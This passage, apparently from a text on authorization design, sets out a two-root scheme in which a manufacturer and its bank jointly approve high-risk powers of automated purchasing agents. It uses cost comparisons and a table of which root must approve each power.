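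To allow a fast response, a suspension can require less agreement than an approval, as in the emergency plan. Two roots might both have to agree before an agent gets a new power, while either could suspend the agent on its own. A captured root could then stop trade by suspending everything, so a suspension should lapse after, say, 24 hours unless the other root confirms it or the root that issued it gives evidence of fraud.

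The two roots can avoid confusion about responsibility by vouching for different things. The manufacturer can confirm that it owes the money, and its bank can confirm that the account belongs to the supplier. If the account is wrong, the mistake is clearly the bank's.

A single root is better when mistakes are small and reversible, because extra checks would be more trouble than the mistakes they prevent. It is a poor choice for powers that can do lasting damage or let the root's holders give themselves more power.

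### Which of the manufacturer's powers need a second root

The bank is a natural choice for the second root, B. It has different owners, staff and software, and it has to carry out the payments anyway. It is subject to the same courts, but the manufacturer is more likely to face fraud or a dishonest executive than a government that wants to forge purchase orders.

Requiring B's approval for every payment would be a waste of money. The agents make about 200 payments a day, or 50,000 in a year of 250 working days, so if each approval cost $2, approvals would cost $100,000 a year. With a ceiling of $250,000 a day and a 0.5% chance that R fails, the expected loss is $1,250 a year if someone notices within a day, and $25,000 even if nobody notices for 20 working days.

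Changing a supplier's account number is different, because one false change redirects every later payment. If a large supplier sends an invoice for about $48,000 every week, a thief could collect $600,000 in three months, for an expected loss of $3,000 a year. If the manufacturer made 40 such changes a year and the bank charged $20 to confirm each one independently, the total would be $800 a year, so the second root is worth having here.

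| Power | Who must approve it |
| --- | --- |
| Ordering goods, and paying a supplier at the account on file within the limits | R |
| Changing a supplier's account number | R and B |
| Raising P's limit above $60,000, or the ceiling for all agents together | R and B |
| Certifying a new issuing authority | R and B |
| Changing this list | R and B |
| Suspending an agent | R or B |

Without the fifth row, R's officers could remove B from the other rows and then act without B's signature. The supplier's software must also enforce the row on new issuing authorities by rejecting any that lack B's signature.

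Under these rules, the nearly bankrupt manufacturer would have needed the bank's approval for its new issuing authority. It could still have used an old one, since routine orders need only R. For large orders, the supplier should therefore ask for a statement, signed by B, that the bank has set the money aside. R's officers can't produce that signature, even if they all agree.
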